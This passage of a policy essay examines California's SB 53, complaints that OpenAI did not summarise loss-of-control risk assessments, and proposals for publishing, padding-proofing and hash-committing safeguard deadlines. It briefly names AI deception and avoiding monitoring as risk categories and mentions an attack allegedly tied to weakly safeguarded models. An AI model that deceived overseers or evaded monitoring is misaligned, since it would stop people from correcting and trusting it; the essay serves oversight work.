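The complaint is more convincing on loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. SB 53 also requires a summary of every catastrophic-risk assessment made under the framework, with its results. The Preparedness Framework covers part of the subject, because it rates a model's ability to improve AI systems. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a "High"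 rating for that ability in November, its first for a publicly released model. But the loss-of-control tiers also cover deception and avoiding monitoring, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assessed those dangers under the framework. If it did, it should have summarised the results. If it didn't, the dispute is about whether the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" excused it.

Only the attorney general can seek a penalty. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. A single fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered, so publicity may deter companies more than the fine does. The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it does not appear to have announced a penalty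 over either complaint.

California sued OpenAI in November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, leading to the attack on Hugging Face. The claims it describes, public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, don't depend on whether OpenAI published its tiers. OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but had asked California to strengthen it in August, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

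Whatever the legal outcome, the Midas Project could find the gap because OpenAI had published a list of four categories that the group could compare with OpenAI's system cards. Outsiders could not tell that a safeguard was late if the company had never published a date for it.

### What reviewers can see

Several outside groups already grade AI companies, but they grade what a company has done by a certain day, so their results don't show whether it finished late. This is true of the Future of Life Institute's index, Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments, and Stelling and colleagues' scores for safety frameworks. If a company promised a safeguard for March and finished it in September, a study published in October would give it the same score as a company that had finished on time.

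Repeating a study would help a little. If researchers score the same company every six months and a safeguard first appears in the second round, the company disclosed it between the two rounds. For Anthropic's broad security upgrade, planned to take 497 days, the six-month window would make the overrun ratio uncertain by about 0.37, which is tolerable. For the 43-day Phase 1 project, the uncertainty would be about 4.2, as large as the ratio itself. If companies published the promised and actual dates, adding columns for them would take researchers much less work than scoring more often.

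METR's reviews go deeper because companies give METR's staff access to models and, in some cases, internal systems. But METR mainly judges whether models are dangerous or safeguards are weak, and does not audit schedules. If companies also had to approve reports on their dates, as OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, they could delay the news that they were late.

Embedded evaluators are in the best position to check dates. They could compare the public date with the team's internal plan, see whether managers had moved staff off the project, and watch the completion test. A useful reporting standard would let them publish, without the company's approval, whether and when the safeguard passed its test. This would not normally reveal how the safeguard works.

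Evaluators depend on the company for access, and sometimes for money, so they may hesitate to embarrass it. The people qualified to do this work also move between the groups involved. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Since working on it, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California emergency office that receives the companies' reports, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves are probably unavoidable in a small field, but they are a reason for a second group to check the evaluator's findings from time to time.

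### Objections to publishing dates

Publishing a date for a security project can help attackers. If a company announces that it will start monitoring its training systems on 1 July, a thief knows to act before then, and has more time if the company misses the date. Companies can publish dates without the details, for example "security project 4, due 1 July". SB 53 has a workable model for this. It lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but the company must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. If the date itself is sensitive, the company could publish it after finishing the work.

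Companies could also protect themselves by padding, which means promising later dates than they expect to need. Asking each company for two dates, one it thinks it has a 50% chance of meeting and one it thinks it has a 90% chance of meeting, would make padding visible. An honest forecaster should miss the 50% date about half the time. If the projects were independent, an honest forecaster would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting ten such dates out of ten. Companies could still pad, but they would have to misstate their probabilities as well as their dates.

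The hardest problem is that companies may promise less, as xAI did after missing its deadline. A rule that punished every missed date would make this worse. A better rule would penalise a company for leaving out an entry, falsifying one or failing to update it, but not for being late. The company would then have to give a date, even if only a wide range, for every safeguard it says it will need for its next risk tier.

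Companies scored on whether they meet their dates could respond by naming fewer safeguards. An auditor who knew what a company was building could notice some omissions. Scorers can also report the number of dated promises next to the on-time rate, so that a company that kept its only promise does not look better than one that kept nine out of ten.

Finally, staff might rush the work to meet a public date. The launch of GPT-4o shows that a fixed date can reduce the time for safety tests, although that date was for a product. In 2024, Anthropic took three extra days to improve its tests, and a good record of dates should not make that choice look like a failure. If companies give a reason for each revised date, readers can see when a short delay led to a better test. Strict criteria for completion would also help, because half-finished work would not meet them.

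The assessor could also repeat the test after 90 days of normal use. OpenAI's parental controls launched on time, but Common Sense Media later found that the alerts to parents often failed. A second test at 90 days might have revealed this nine months earlier.

### Filing in confidence and publishing later

A company that can't publish an entry could file it with a regulator on the day it makes the promise. The regulator would have the original date and wording, so the company could not quietly rewrite them. But customers, researchers and competitors' safety teams could not see the entry, and would have to trust the regulator to notice a delay and act on it. California's confidential summaries already have this weakness.

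Delayed publication would still provide most of the benefit. For example, a company might have to publish each entry when it finishes the work or one year after the original target date, whichever comes first. Without the one-year limit, the entry for a project that was never finished would never become public. Businesses choosing a model would still lack the current dates, but they could see how accurate the company's earlier dates had been.

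A company can also prove, without involving a regulator, that nobody has altered a secret entry. On the day it makes a promise, it would publish a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the entry's text. Changing one letter changes the code, and it is practically impossible to work back from the code to the text. Once the company published the text, anyone could recalculate the code and check that it matches. Each entry should include some random characters so that an attacker can't find the text by testing likely wordings. The company would also have to number its entries and reveal all of them by a set date. Otherwise, it might seal ten promises and reveal only the seven it had kept.

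In the meantime, a regulator could publish totals, such as how many safeguards were due in a year and how many were late. California's emergency office must already publish anonymous, combined figures on safety incidents. This would work less well for dates, because few companies are large enough to be covered. If one company filed most of the entries, as Anthropic would on the present record, the totals would mostly describe that company, and delays at the others could go unnoticed.

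SB 53's details are still open to change. Ziosi and colleagues say California has to decide early how detailed companies' frameworks should be, and they expect this and other early choices to shape the state's approach for years. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that the state also published recommendations for new legislation on 18 November 2026, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. A duty to file safety dates would fit within that oversight, and the emergency office already has a confidential channel to the companies that would have to file them.
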